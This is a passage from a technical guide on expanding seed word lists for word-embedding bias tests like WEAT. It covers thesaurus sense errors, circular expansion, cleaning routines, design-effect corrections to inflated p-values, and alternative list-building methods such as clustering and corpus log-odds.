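- *sticking* and *undershot*, apparently from *beetle* in the sense of jutting out, as in beetle brows
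- *snook* and *fathead*, apparently because a roach is also a fish

That leaves twelve words that are new and refer to small creatures, and some of those, such as *worm* and *arachnid*, aren't insects.

Some of these senses come from the training text. If Wikipedia has more about the sport than about the insect, the vector for *cricket* mostly reflects the sport. *Cricket* is then a bad seed word too, because WEAT would measure how pleasant the sport is. If expanding a seed word brings in many wrong neighbours, the seed word itself may therefore be a bad choice.

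Other senses come from the thesaurus pairs that Ponti and colleagues used to build the specialised space, because a thesaurus includes a word's rare senses as well as its common ones. WordNet, one of their sources, lists *He*, the chemical symbol, as a synonym of *helium*. In lower case the symbol is spelled the same as the pronoun, which would explain why *helium* is on the male list. The flower list has three insults for gay or effeminate men at k = 2 and a fourth at k = 3. Some of them evidently came from *pansy*, but at least one must have come from another seed word, because *pansy* can add only two words at k = 2.

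Expanding a word list with a thesaurus can miss a word's intended sense entirely, as happens with *novel*. WordNet has no synonyms for the noun but links the adjective to *new*. At k = 5, the neighbours of *novel* are *new*, *untried*, *groundbreaking*, *newfound* and *untested*, none of which relates to books. The search found seven arts seed words and each contributes k words, so *novel* alone makes a seventh of the additions wrong at every k.

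Less obvious wrong words can blur the comparison between the target sets. *Literature* seems to have brought in *dissertation*, *treatise* and *monograph*, which fit scholarly literature better than fiction. *Science* seems to have brought in *learning*, *erudition*, *education* and *lore*, which fit its old meaning of knowledge in general. These additions make the two sets more alike by moving both towards scholarship.

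One remedy is to filter the thesaurus before using it. *Improve Lexicon-based Word Embeddings By Word Sense Disambiguation* (2017) filtered synonyms by word sense and got similarities closer to human ratings, especially for words with several senses. This might have kept *helium* away from *he*, but it would not have helped with *cricket*, where the wrong sense came from the text.

### Lost contrast and shared words

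The male list contains *herself*, which probably came in as a neighbour of *him*. It passed the filter because, unlike *she*, *her* and *hers*, it is not a female seed word. The shorter table in the paper's main text omits *herself* and *helium*, which appear only in the appendix. The main-text table also omits good words from other lists, such as *experimentation*, so the omissions don't look like an attempt to hide errors.

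At k = 4, six of the 29 added male words are also among the 25 added female words, so they can't help to distinguish the two lists. The six are *theirs*, *sire*, *parent*, *beget*, *herself* and *own*. *Sire* and *beget* are on both lists because WordNet groups them with *father* and *mother* as verbs for producing offspring.

Many of the other additions are gender-neutral. Only 14 of the 29 male words, such as *nephew* and *stepbrother*, refer to males by definition. The rest include *cousin*, *comrade*, *who* and *ironically*. On the female list, 14 of the 25 words refer to females by definition, and the rest include *sibling*, *procreate* and *jealously*. Some of these may be there because the program has to return four words for each pronoun, and pronouns have few real synonyms.

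### Repeated words

At k = 4, the male list has four informal words for a grandfather (*grandpa*, *granddad*, *grandad* and *granddaddy*) as well as the seed word *grandfather*. *Husband* is not on the male list at any k, although *wife* is on the female list from k = 2. Expansion can therefore make a test count one relative five times and omit another.

Plurals and spelling variants have the same effect. *Orchid* seems to have retrieved *orchids* and two Latin names for orchids, *orchis* and *orchidaceae*. The insect list has both *mosquitos* and *mosquitoes* from k = 3, and the arts list has both *theatre* and *theater* at k = 5. These words are correct, so a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will leave them in.

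### From two neighbours to five

A smaller k gives a shorter list, but many of the worst errors in the gender test are already there at k = 2.

| k | Added words on both the male and female lists | Some errors that first appear at this k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *herself*, *theirs* | *helium* (male), *jealously* (female), *untried* (arts) |
| 3 | the same, plus *own*, *sire*, *beget* | *who* (male), *groundbreaking* (arts) |
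| 4 | the same, plus *parent* | *ironically* (male), *procreate* (female), *lore* (science) |
| 5 | no new ones | *hesitates* (male), *affections* (female), *astrology* (science) |

A wrong word added at k = 2 stays in the list at every larger k, because a word's two nearest neighbours are also among its three nearest. Any set of printed lists can therefore be checked quickly for words that disappear as k grows. The only one in the flower list is *glovers*, which appears at k = 2 but is replaced by *clovers* at k = 3, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

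Raising k changes the kind of error. At k = 2, the wrong words mostly come from a word's second sense or a missing contrast. By k = 5, there are more words like *astrology*, which is close to the category but doesn't belong to it. Reviewers will disagree more about these words than about *helium*.

### Faults inherited from the seeds and the text

Expanding a questionable seed word adds more words like it. With k = 2, four words for hardship on WEAT's unpleasant list (*jail*, *prison*, *poverty* and *cancer*) appear to have added *gaol*, *penitentiary*, *imprison*, *incarcerate*, *destitution*, *impoverishment*, *leukemia* and *prostate*. Each is a reasonable neighbour, but together they shift the list further from dislike and towards hardship.

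The words that expansion brings in also depend on the text used to build the search space. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, expanded English and Spanish lists with 100 nearest neighbours to change the bias of embeddings trained on tweets and Wikipedia. Their Spanish search space was built from less varied text than the English one, and it returned mostly formal words from news and scientific articles. These words were a poor fit for tweets, but no embedding with more casual language was readily available.

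Spanish, unlike English, has grammatical gender, and nouns of the same gender tend to lie closer together. Nearly all the nouns on the translated science, mathematics and arts lists are feminine, so a search around *ciencia* (*science*) is likely to favour other feminine nouns. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with adjectives, using both the masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

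### Circular expansion

Searching for new words in the embedding under test can add words that reflect the bias being measured. If the embedding associates nursing with women, the search may find *nurse* among the nearest neighbours of the female seed words and add it to the female attribute set. A test of whether care work is close to "female" words then partly measures whether care work is close to *nurse*.

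In an invented example, *caregiver* has a cosine of 0.20 with each of four male words and each of four female words, so its association score is zero. The search then adds *nurse*, which has a cosine of 0.60 with *caregiver*, to the female set. The female mean rises to (4 × 0.20 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.28, and the score becomes 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08. *Caregiver* now appears to lean female, although it is no closer to *she* or *woman* than before.

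*Nurse* is a neighbour of *she* only because the embedding is biased, so the higher WEAT score reflects something real. But the neighbour list already shows this bias, so reporting the list and the raised score as two findings would count the same association twice.

A careful reviewer can spot *nurse* on a list of female words, but can't spot the same fault by reading a target set. When the seed words lean male, a biased embedding ranks male-leaning science words higher (see the previous section). The words it returns may all be real science words, so the reviewer has no reason to remove any, and the bias lies in which science words are missing. Finding those words requires a different search, either in an embedding trained on other text or in a source that lists the whole category, such as a university's full list of science subjects.

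### A cleaning routine

The errors above suggest a fixed order of work, which the builder should finish before calculating any bias scores.

1. Write down what a word must be to qualify.
2. Compare the complete expanded lists, and delete every word that is on two opposing lists. Restore a word to one side only if the definition clearly puts it there, as with *herself*.
3. Merge plurals, spelling variants and other forms of the same word, including forms of the seed words.
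4. Look up each remaining word in a sample of sentences from the text used to train the embedding under test, and delete it if another sense dominates. Check any seed word with mostly wrong neighbours in the same way.
5. Have at least two people judge each word separately, without knowing what result the builder expects.
6. Add obvious missing counterparts, such as *husband* for *wife*.
7. Keep a record of every deleted word and the reason.

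For lists of words for groups of people, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) provides a definition that can be used in the first step. A word must refer to the group or a member of it, be correct English, and belong to only one group. It must not rest on a stereotype, as *nurse* does for women, and it must not be a compound such as *male developer* or a person's name. The rule against names can't apply to tests that use names to stand for groups.

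They recommend including both singulars and plurals, which is the opposite of step 3. They use their lists to count how often a text mentions each group, so a list without plurals would miss some mentions. WEAT averages over the words on a list, so an extra form of a word gives its concept more weight.

Applied to the male and female additions at k = 4, the routine leaves fewer than half of the words.

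| Stage | Male words | Female words |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the program | 29 | 25 |
| After deleting shared words, but keeping *herself* as female | 23 | 20 |
| After merging variants | 20 | 16 |
| After deleting words that don't refer to one gender | 10 | 11 |

The surviving lists still lack counterparts. *Stepmother*, *widow* and *wife* have no male partners, and *grandson* has no female one.

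Bailey, Williams and Cimpian carried out most of these steps for *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (2022), which compared words for people with words for women and men. They started from published gender lists, removed words with stereotyped connotations, such as words about leadership or personal relationships, and added synonyms from WordNet. Six people who didn't know the hypothesis then rated how well each word fitted its concept, from 1 to 9. No word scored below the midpoint, so the researchers kept them all. They also added three words that at least two raters had suggested and eight missing counterparts, such as *female's* to match *male's*. The final lists had 38 words for women and 36 for men.

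### What judges agree on

What judges are asked matters as much as how many judges there are. Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016), in *Empath*, asked three crowdworkers how strongly each word related to a topic, and kept the word if two of them found it at least weakly related. The workers accepted 96 per cent of the candidates. Asking about relatedness helps to explain why *mom* stayed on the list for domestic work, since many people surely associate mothers with it. For a bias test, judges should decide whether each word is an example of the category.

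Di Natale and Garcia applied a stricter rule, keeping a word only if both judges accepted it, and well under half of the fastText neighbours passed. The two studies also used different embeddings and list lengths, so the rule can't explain the whole gap.

Judges also disagree. In Di Natale and Garcia's study, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges beyond chance, was 0.59 for positive words and 0.65 for negative ones. Of the words that Empath's crowdworkers rejected, 36 per cent had one vote in favour. The majority may sometimes have been wrong. For example, the workers removed *semester* from the list for work, although LIWC, an established collection of word lists for text analysis, includes it in its work list.

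### The cost in time and bias

Hiring crowdworkers to check the words is inexpensive. Fast and colleagues paid $4.20 to check 200 words, and $840 for all 200 of Empath's lists. Checking raised the average correlation between Empath's word counts and LIWC's from 0.900 to 0.906, which was not a significant improvement. This result is not a reason to skip the check for WEAT, because WEAT gives every word on a list the same weight, however rare it is, whereas a rare wrong word hardly affects a count over millions of words of text.

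Reading sentences takes longer. If a judge needs a minute per word, the 106 words that k = 4 added to the gender test take just under two hours. Taking 100 neighbours for each of the 29 seed words that the program found could produce 2,900 candidates, which would take each judge 48 hours. Builders who want very long lists will be tempted to remove wrong words less carefully. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ended up with 200 to 400 words after accounting for overlaps and a step that a footnote describes only as "manual removal of odd terms", which is too brief for anyone to repeat it.

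Cleaning a list also introduces the builder's own views. When Görge and colleagues checked 324 pairs of gender words, mostly suggested by a language model, they kept 142. They also cut a widely used published list from 222 pairs to 171. One team member made the decisions at each step. Some were easy, such as removing *European* from the words for Christians, but others could have gone differently, such as removing *conservative* from the words for Judaism as a mere association, though Conservative Judaism is a major denomination.

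A builder who already knows the scores can do more damage, because they can delete the doubtful words that weaken the result they want and easily find a reason afterwards. Using judges who don't know the hypothesis reduces this risk, but the builder still writes the definition and chooses the judges. If the builder keeps a record of the deleted words, other researchers can put the doubtful ones back and see whether the result changes.

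## How expansion changes the measured bias

Cleaning removes the wrong words from an expanded list, but the correct words that remain still change the score. If a share f of each target set consists of added words, then

new gap = (1 − f) · gap between the seed words + f · gap between the added words

where the gap is the difference between the two target sets' mean association scores. The effect size d also depends on the spread of the scores, and p depends on the number of words, so the three figures can move in different directions.

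In the worked example, the four science words score 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01, and the four arts words score −0.03, −0.05, 0.00 and −0.04. The table shows what happens when each set grows to eight words.

| Words added to each target set | Gap | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 1.65 | 1/70 (0.014) |
| A near-copy of every seed word, with the same score | 0.070 | 1.71 | 1/12,870 (0.00008) |
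| Four typical words, all scoring exactly the set's mean | 0.070 | 1.81 | 1/12,870 (0.00008) |
| Four unrelated words, scoring 0.03, −0.03, 0.02 and −0.02 | 0.035 | 1.01 | 311/12,870 (0.024) |

### Near-copies

Many added words are near-copies of a seed word, such as *orchids* for *orchid*. If every copy has the same score as its seed word, the gap can't change. But d still rises slightly because Brunet and colleagues, like the original code, use the sample standard deviation. It divides by n − 1 instead of n, which inflates the standard deviation less for 16 words than for 8. Dividing by n gives d = 1.76 in both cases.

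Expanding each set from four words to eight lowers the p-value from 1/70 to 1/12,870, although we have learned nothing new about the embedding. There are 12,870 ways to split 16 words into two groups of eight, and only the real split separates the scores this well. With eight seed words per set and k = 4, each set could grow to 40 words. There are about 10²³ ways to split 80 words in half, so p could become extremely small even though only eight words in each set were chosen directly.

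After expansion, the permutation test gives p-values that are too small because it moves every word independently. If *orchid* has a high score, *orchids* almost certainly does too, but a random split often puts the two in opposite groups, where they cancel out. This makes extreme splits look rarer than they should. Keeping each seed word and its neighbours together when reshuffling fixes the problem. The worked example then has eight blocks and 70 possible splits, and p is 1/70 again.

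Real neighbours don't have identical scores, so they add some information. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose that a list consists of clusters of m words, that every word's score has variance σ², and that two scores in the same cluster have a correlation of r. The sum of one cluster's scores then has the variance

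m·σ² + m(m − 1)·r·σ² = m·σ² · (1 + (m − 1)r)

Independent words would give m·σ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of words n by it gives the number of independent words that would estimate the mean equally well:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With eight seed words and k neighbours added for each, m is k + 1. The table shows the effective number of words in one target set.

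| Correlation r | k = 2 (24 words) | k = 4 (40 words) | k = 10 (88 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 40 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 17.1 | 22.2 | 29.3 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The effective number can't exceed 8/r, however many neighbours the program adds. With r = 0.5, going from two neighbours per seed word to ten adds 64 words to the list but only 2.7 to the effective number. Adding two new seed words instead, with two neighbours each, would raise the effective number by 3.0. Builders who want a more precise score should therefore look for new seed words before raising k.

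The builder can estimate r from the scores themselves. For example, let the four science words have one neighbour each, with scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The usual estimate compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them:

r = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1)·MSW)

Here MSB, the mean square between clusters, is 0.000579, and MSW, the mean square within clusters, is 0.0000875. This gives r = 0.74, so the eight science words carry about as much information as 4.6 independent words. The estimate of r is rough because there are only four clusters. It also has to be calculated separately for each target set, because pooling the sets would count the difference between science and arts as similarity within clusters and inflate r.

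Even the corrected number may be too high, because the formula assumes that different clusters are independent. Lauscher and colleagues' science list includes *biophysics*, *biochemistry*, *astrophysics* and *astrobiology*. These words probably came from at least three seed words, but pairs of them overlap.

Copies distort the result more when only some seed words have them. If the science set gains four copies of its lowest-scoring word while every arts word gains one copy, the gap falls to 0.055 and d to 1.58. If the four copies are of the highest-scoring science word, the gap rises to 0.080 and d to 1.77. Running the test on the average of each seed word's score and its neighbours' scores prevents both errors, because every seed word counts once and its neighbours only make its score less noisy.

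### Typical words and unrelated words

Adding words that score exactly the mean of their set raises d to 1.81 without widening the gap, because the new scores lie in the middle of each group and reduce the overall spread. So d can rise after expansion even if the science words lean no further towards male words than the seed words did, and the gap has to be checked as well.

Unrelated words have the opposite effect. Those in the table average zero in both sets, so they halve the gap. They also reduce the standard deviation, from 0.0424 to 0.0345, so d falls by only 39 per cent. If their scores were three times as large (0.09, −0.09, 0.06 and −0.06), the gap would still be 0.035 but d would be 0.56. Adding the same four words to both target sets would give the same result.

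The p-value for the unrelated words is 0.024, which is still significant. In the earlier example of replacing seed words, a pair of four-word lists with d = 0.99 had p = 0.114. Longer lists can make a weaker separation significant, even if half of the words are unrelated to the subject.

Adding enough unrelated words to the lists would make the result nonsignificant, but that would be weak evidence that the embedding is unbiased. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but can't prove that it doesn't. If a researcher removes bias from an embedding, expands the lists, and then finds no significant effect, the added words may only have weakened the test.

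### Words added to the attribute sets

Expanding the attribute sets has a different effect, because the permutation test never reshuffles them. Adding a perfect copy of every male and female word leaves all association scores unchanged, and therefore d and p as well.

Words that appear in both attribute sets shrink the scores. Let A and B have n words each, of which h are on both lists. Call the shared words C and the remaining words A′ and B′. Then

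s(w, A, B) = [Σ cos(w, a) over A′ + Σ cos(w, c) over C] / n − [Σ cos(w, b) over B′ + Σ cos(w, c) over C] / n

The two sums over C cancel. Since A′ and B′ each have n − h words, what remains is

s(w, A, B) = ((n − h)/n) · s(w, A′, B′)

Words shared by both sets shrink every target word's score by the same factor, so d and p are the same as they would be without the shared words. If 6 of the 25 words in each set are shared, the factor is 19/25, or 0.76. If the unshared words alone give the eight scores of the worked example, the gap falls from 0.070 to 0.053 and d remains 1.65. The lists of Black and white surnames, which shared 19 of their 20 names, were an extreme case.

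The cancellation requires attribute sets of equal size, which expansion rarely produces. With k = 4, Lauscher and colleagues' program added 29 male words and 25 female words, 6 of them shared. If someone used only these added words as attribute sets, each shared word would have a weight of 1/29 on the male side and 1/25 on the female side. The score would be

s(w, A, B) = (23/29) · mean over A′ − (19/25) · mean over B′ − (24/725) · mean over C

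where each mean is w's average cosine with the words in that set. The last term is left over because 6/29 − 6/25 = −24/725. As the three weights add up to zero, the formula can also be written as

s(w, A, B) = 0.76 · s(w, A′, B′) + 0.033 · s(w, A′, C)

The second part is an unintended comparison of the unshared male words with the six shared words. It is usually small. If science words are on average closer to the unshared male words than to the shared words by 0.15, and arts words by 0.05, the difference of 0.10 is multiplied by a weight of 0.033 and adds 0.0033 to a gap of 0.053. Including the seed words brings the sets to 37 and 33 words and lowers the weight to 0.020. Deleting the shared words from both sets removes the second part.

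Gender-neutral words that are on only one list, such as *comrade*, also dilute the scores, but their similarities to the target words don't cancel. Suppose they halve all eight scores and also raise or lower each by 0.01, because some target words happen to be closer to one list's neutral words. If these errors alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 in the order of the scores above, the gap is 0.035 and d falls from 1.65 to 1.29. The drop comes entirely from the errors, which are now larger relative to the remaining association.

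### Selection that raises the score

A search in the embedding under test can favour words that share the seed words' bias, as the section on nearest neighbours explained. An invented example shows how much this can matter. There are eight more science words and eight more arts words, all correct:

- science: 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.04
- arts: −0.07, −0.05, −0.04, −0.02, 0.00, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05

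The program adds four words to each set. Apart from gender, all the candidates are equally similar to the seed words. The science seeds lean male on average, so the program picks the four most male-leaning science words. It also picks the four most female-leaning arts words, because the arts seeds lean female on average.

| List | Words per set | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed words only | 4 | 0.070 | 1.65 |
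| Seed words and the four selected words | 8 | 0.085 | 1.75 |
| Seed words and all eight candidates | 12 | 0.043 | 1.03 |

The expansion raises the effect size d and lowers the p-value to 1/12,870, so the researcher seems to have confirmed the original result with twice as many words. But using all the available words would have cut d by more than a third.

Real candidate words also differ in ways other than gender, so gender would determine fewer of the choices and the distortion would usually be smaller. The example also assumes that the seed words are more biased than the wider category. If all science words leaned male to the same degree, the search could not pick out more male-leaning ones, and the score would hardly change.

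### Before-and-after comparisons

Published WEAT scores for the same embedding before and after an expansion appear to be rare. Lauscher and colleagues report scores only for their unexpanded seed words. In the original embeddings, the seed words for science and arts gave a d of 1.30 in fastText, 1.28 in GloVe and 0.81 in CBOW, where it was not significant. Anyone with the same embeddings could calculate the missing scores from the published expanded lists. A change of 0.1 after expansion would be small compared with the difference of almost 0.5 between embeddings.

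An and colleagues made the closest published comparison when they tested scales expanded with neighbours, but they measured how well a scale separated positive from negative words, not how biased an embedding was.

The evidence on the number of base pairs is better. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) built a scale from poor to rich by averaging the difference vectors of up to 42 pairs, such as *rich* and *poor* or *luxury* and *cheap*. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 words, including *steak*, *opera* and *plumber*, from working class to upper class. To see how many pairs the scale needed, they tried random sets of pairs of each size and calculated how closely the words' positions on the scale matched the ratings.

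Single pairs had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the ratings. All 42 pairs together reached 0.53 in an embedding trained on books. Most of the improvement came from adding the first few pairs, and the results for 10 pairs did not differ substantially from those for 40. Antoniak and Mimno say that using more pairs increases performance slightly, which describes the later additions better than the first few.

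The design-effect formula helps to explain the levelling off. If all pairs are equally good and equally correlated with each other, the correlation with the ratings grows with the square root of the effective number of pairs. The rise from 0.2 to 0.53 then makes the 42 pairs equivalent to (0.53/0.2)², or about seven, independent pairs. Several of the 42 overlap. The list includes *rich* and *poor*, *richer* and *poorer*, and *richest* and *poorest*, and *cheap* occurs in three pairs.

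The choice of concept mattered more than the number of pairs. In the same embedding, ten gender pairs gave a correlation of 0.76 with ratings of how masculine or feminine the words were. Forty-two wealth pairs gave 0.53, and five race pairs gave 0.27. The training text also mattered. Seven race pairs gave 0.75 in the Google News embedding and 0.44 in one trained on web pages.

Kozlowski and colleagues also shuffled the 42 pairs, so that *rich* might be matched with *impoverished* instead of *poor*, and the scale performed only marginally worse. This is expected, because the average difference between paired words equals the difference between the two groups' averages, however the words are matched. Pairing can affect such a scale only if the individual differences are rescaled before averaging. Antoniak and Mimno's ten gender pairs fared worse when shuffled because their method used principal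 components, which depend on the pairing.

### Better pairs instead of more pairs

In *Forging Better Axes*, Boutyline and Johnston (2023) tested several reliability measures for recognising good word pairs and found that one they call PairDir best predicted how accurate a scale would be. PairDir measures how parallel a pair's difference vector is to those of the other pairs. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to the R package text2map, repeats part of their analysis with eight pairs for softness and hardness in the Google News embedding.

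| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| *soft, hard* | 0.297 |
| *softest, hardest* | 0.256 |
| *softer, harder* | 0.229 |
| *supple, tough* | 0.192 |
| *fluffy, firm* | 0.144 |
| *pliable, rigid* | 0.124 |
| *mushy, solid* | 0.110 |
| *delicate, dense* | −0.004 |

PairDir rates *delicate* and *dense* as a poor pair, which makes sense because they are not opposites. But the three highest scores belong to three forms of a single pair. Their difference vectors are presumably parallel partly because the three pairs contain almost the same words, so PairDir can give near-copies high scores. Cronbach's alpha, which Du and colleagues used, has the same weakness. Expanding a list until its reliability looks high may therefore produce a list of inflected forms of the same few words.

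To replace *delicate*, Boutyline and Johnston tried each of about 100,000 words, took the 100 with the highest PairDir scores, and chose among them by hand. The manual step is essential. In the guide's test of 100 random words paired with *dense*, the highest-scoring were *vomitous*, *doosras* (a type of delivery in cricket) and *lopper*. All three scored about 0.05, higher than *delicate*, although none means the opposite of *dense*. A full search would find better words than this small sample did, but also more accidental matches.

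*A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reliability coefficient, calculated from simulated documents whose word probabilities shift step by step. Such measures can detect when the words on a list don't represent the same concept. But a list of hardship words labeled "unpleasant" could still score well, because its words consistently represent the same concept, even though it is the wrong one.

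### Better coverage or a different concept

A fall in d after an expansion can mean that the seed words exaggerated the bias and the wider list covers the concept better, or that the added words belong to a different concept or to none. In this section's invented examples, adding eight correct words to each set lowered d from 1.65 to 1.03, and adding four unrelated words instead lowered it to 1.01. A rise in d is just as ambiguous, since it can come from typical words, biased selection or a shift towards a more strongly gendered concept.

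Scoring the added words separately is a good first step. In the example with correct words, the added science and arts words had a gap of 0.03, in the same direction as the seed words. The unrelated words had a gap of zero. However, correct words can also have a gap of zero if the stereotype applies only to the best-known sciences, so the separate score shows which words changed the measured bias, but not why.

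Checking the words against a definition of the concept written before the expansion is more decisive. Judges who don't know the scores remove every word that doesn't meet the definition. If d then returns to its old value, the removed words caused the change. If d stays at its new level, the wider list has revealed something about the concept that the seed words missed. The builder can also remove one seed word's neighbours at a time to see whether a single cluster, such as the sports terms that came from *cricket*, accounts for most of the difference.

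Whether expansion improves the score can depend on what the researcher meant by the concept. WEAT's science list includes physics, chemistry and astronomy but no life science. With k = 4, the expansion adds *biology*, *biochemistry* and *astrobiology*. If *biology* is less strongly associated with male words than *physics* is, d may fall. The new score is better for a researcher studying science as a whole, but it doesn't measure the right concept for one studying the physical sciences.

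A second list from an unrelated source, such as a university's list of subjects, is a stronger check. If its score is close to the expanded list's, better coverage becomes the more likely explanation for the change in measured bias.

For attribute sets, human ratings can serve as the outside standard. A researcher can score words such as those in Kozlowski and colleagues' survey with both the original and the expanded gender lists, then check which list's scores correlate better with the ratings. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines seed words with human ratings to build the scale itself, with the aim of reducing the noise in both. The raters need to resemble the writers of the text, since ratings from Americans surveyed in 2016 are a poor standard for novels from 1900.

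Differences in word frequency can produce results that fit either reading. Neighbours such as *astrometry* and *electrodynamics* are surely much rarer than *physics*, and Valentini and colleagues found that rare words leaned female in GloVe. An expanded science list could therefore look less male just because its words are rarer. Comparing the seed words with added words of similar frequency shows how much of the change remains. If the list is full of technical terms, the additions may include too few common words for this comparison.

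## Other ways to widen a list

A nearest-neighbour search finds only words close to the seed words, so it misses relevant words that aren't near any seed. List builders can also find words by clustering the vocabulary, starting from people's names, counting words in the corpus, searching dictionaries, or asking a language model.

### Clustering the vocabulary

Clustering sorts a whole vocabulary into groups of similar words. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each word to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its words and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

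Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, used clusters to look for gendered topics that the standard tests miss. One of their embeddings came from GAP, a small set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. It had no vectors for 21 of the 25 words on a published list for intelligence, so they needed lists drawn from its own vocabulary. Their procedure has three steps:

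1. Sort the vocabulary into clusters. They used 100 for GAP and 3,000 each for embeddings trained on Google News, Twitter and biomedical papers.
2. Calculate every word's association score with 11 male and 11 female words.
3. Take the most male and the most female words from each cluster (20 of each in their printed lists) and compare them with WEAT.

In a Google News cluster about food, the male words included *juicy_steaks* and *knockwurst*, and the female words included *bake_brownies* and *Lemon_Curd*. Another cluster consisted of basketball players, divided into men's and women's names. Chaloner and Maldonado acknowledge that many of the words they found are not harmfully biased.

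Every cluster had a p-value below 0.001, and d averaged between 1.67 and 1.89 in the four embeddings. These results are not evidence of bias, because the procedure picks words by their association scores and then tests the same scores. A Google News cluster has about 1,000 words on average. If their scores were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the 20 highest and 20 lowest would still give a d of about 1.96, close to the maximum of 1.97 for sets of this size. In GAP, where clusters average 74 words, random scores would give about 1.83. Chaloner and Maldonado's averages are slightly lower than these figures. A fair test would pick the words in an embedding trained on half of the text and score them in one trained on the other half.

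Clustering is more useful for widening a list if the builder ignores gender when picking the words. The builder can find the cluster that contains *physics* and *chemistry* and consider all its other words. The choice then doesn't depend on any single seed word, and since each word belongs to only one cluster, lists from different clusters can't share words. But words usually end up in the same cluster as their plurals and opposites, and the builder has to guess how many clusters will give topics of the right breadth.

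### Starting from names

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, developed an algorithm that needs only an embedding and a list of names. It finds the groups to compare as well as the words associated with them:

1. Remove names with another common use, such as *May* and *Virginia*, and cluster the rest into 12 groups.
2. Cluster the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations.
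3. Within each category, assign every word to the closest name group. For each group, keep the three words with the highest value of (group average − average of all groups) · (word − category average).
4. Test each result against 10,000 random rotations of the name vectors.

The formula in step 3 gives a high value when a word differs from the rest of its category in the same direction as the names differ from other names. Rotating all the name vectors together preserves the distances between names but removes any link between names and words. The program chooses the words again after each rotation, so selection raises the random results as much as the real one. Chaloner and Maldonado's test lacks this safeguard. A standard correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent.

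Swinger and colleagues used first names from US Social Security records. The algorithm grouped the names without information about race or gender, yet one group was 98 per cent female with an average birth year of 1968, and another was 70 per cent Hispanic. A third evidently consisted of Israeli names, a group that an American researcher might not have thought of testing. Crowdworkers then matched the words from the 12 highest-scoring tests for each embedding to name groups according to common stereotypes.

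| Embedding | Significant associations, of 768 possible | Crowd's choice matched the algorithm | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The workers chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have given a match about one time in eight. To take part, workers had to place more than half of a sample of names correctly, and 63 per cent failed to do so. The agreement is therefore among people who know the names well.

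Some of the associations reflect culture more than prejudice. In word2vec, the Israeli names were associated with *kosher*, *hummus* and *bagel*, while a mostly male group that included *Dashaun* and *Jamell* was associated with *aggravated robbery*. The rotation test shows that neither result is due to chance, but a person still has to decide which one is a harmful stereotype.

The main weakness of neighbour expansion is that it depends on what the builder already suspects, and this method avoids that. But it returns only the three most extreme words for each group and category, which isn't enough to show how far the whole category leans. It also misses groups whose names don't form a cluster. No cluster of first names was distinctively Asian American, although a cluster of surnames was.

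Swinger and colleagues also found that their collected words were linked to each other. In word2vec, *hostess* is closer to *volleyball* than to *cornerback*, and *cab driver* is closer to *cornerback*. In 99 per cent of 2,713 such comparisons, the words matched as their name groups predicted. A target list of sports could therefore bring in gender or race even if it contained no words for people.

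### Counting words in the corpus

A builder can also compare how often words occur in text about two groups. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021) does this with 6.7 million US court decisions. It uses pronouns and first names to separate sentences about men from sentences about women, then calculates a weighted log-odds ratio for each word. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's odds in the two groups of sentences, divided by its standard error. The calculation adds counts from the whole collection to keep rare words from getting extreme scores.

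Dividing by the standard error matters because a large ratio can arise by chance. Suppose the male and female sentences have the same total length, and a word occurs three times in the male sentences and once in the female ones. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.10 and the standard error is about 1.15, so the score is 0.95 before any background counts are added. A word that occurs 3,000 times in the male sentences and 1,000 times in the female ones has the same ratio but a score of about 30.

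Baker Gillis kept the 250 most male and 250 most female words and sorted them into twelve themes by hand. In a second version, she grouped the vocabulary into 300 clusters with k-means and kept only the words that were among the 500. The hand-sorted employment words leaned male by 0.19 on average, and the family words leaned female by 0.22. For comparison, the standard deviation among 20,000 common words was 0.074. WEAT's eight career words leaned male by only 0.03, and some of them leaned female.

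The new lists also passed the base-pair stability test, which WEAT's career words had failed. None of the hand-sorted words changed direction when the base pair changed. In the 17 clusters with at least five of the 500 words, 97 per cent of words leaned the same way as the rest of their list.

Baker Gillis took all the employment words from the 250 most male words, which made the test easier to pass because a job that courts mentioned mainly in connection with women could not weaken the result. The average of 0.19 therefore applies only to the most male employment words. Baker Gillis also dropped family terms such as *mother* and *uncle* from the gender words, so part of the improvement may come from better base pairs.

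She then rebuilt the lists for every five-year period in the last century. Changes in the gap between men's and women's workforce participation explained 88 per cent of the variation in the employment score. But the words on the list could change from one period to the next, and two series that both move steadily for decades will usually correlate.

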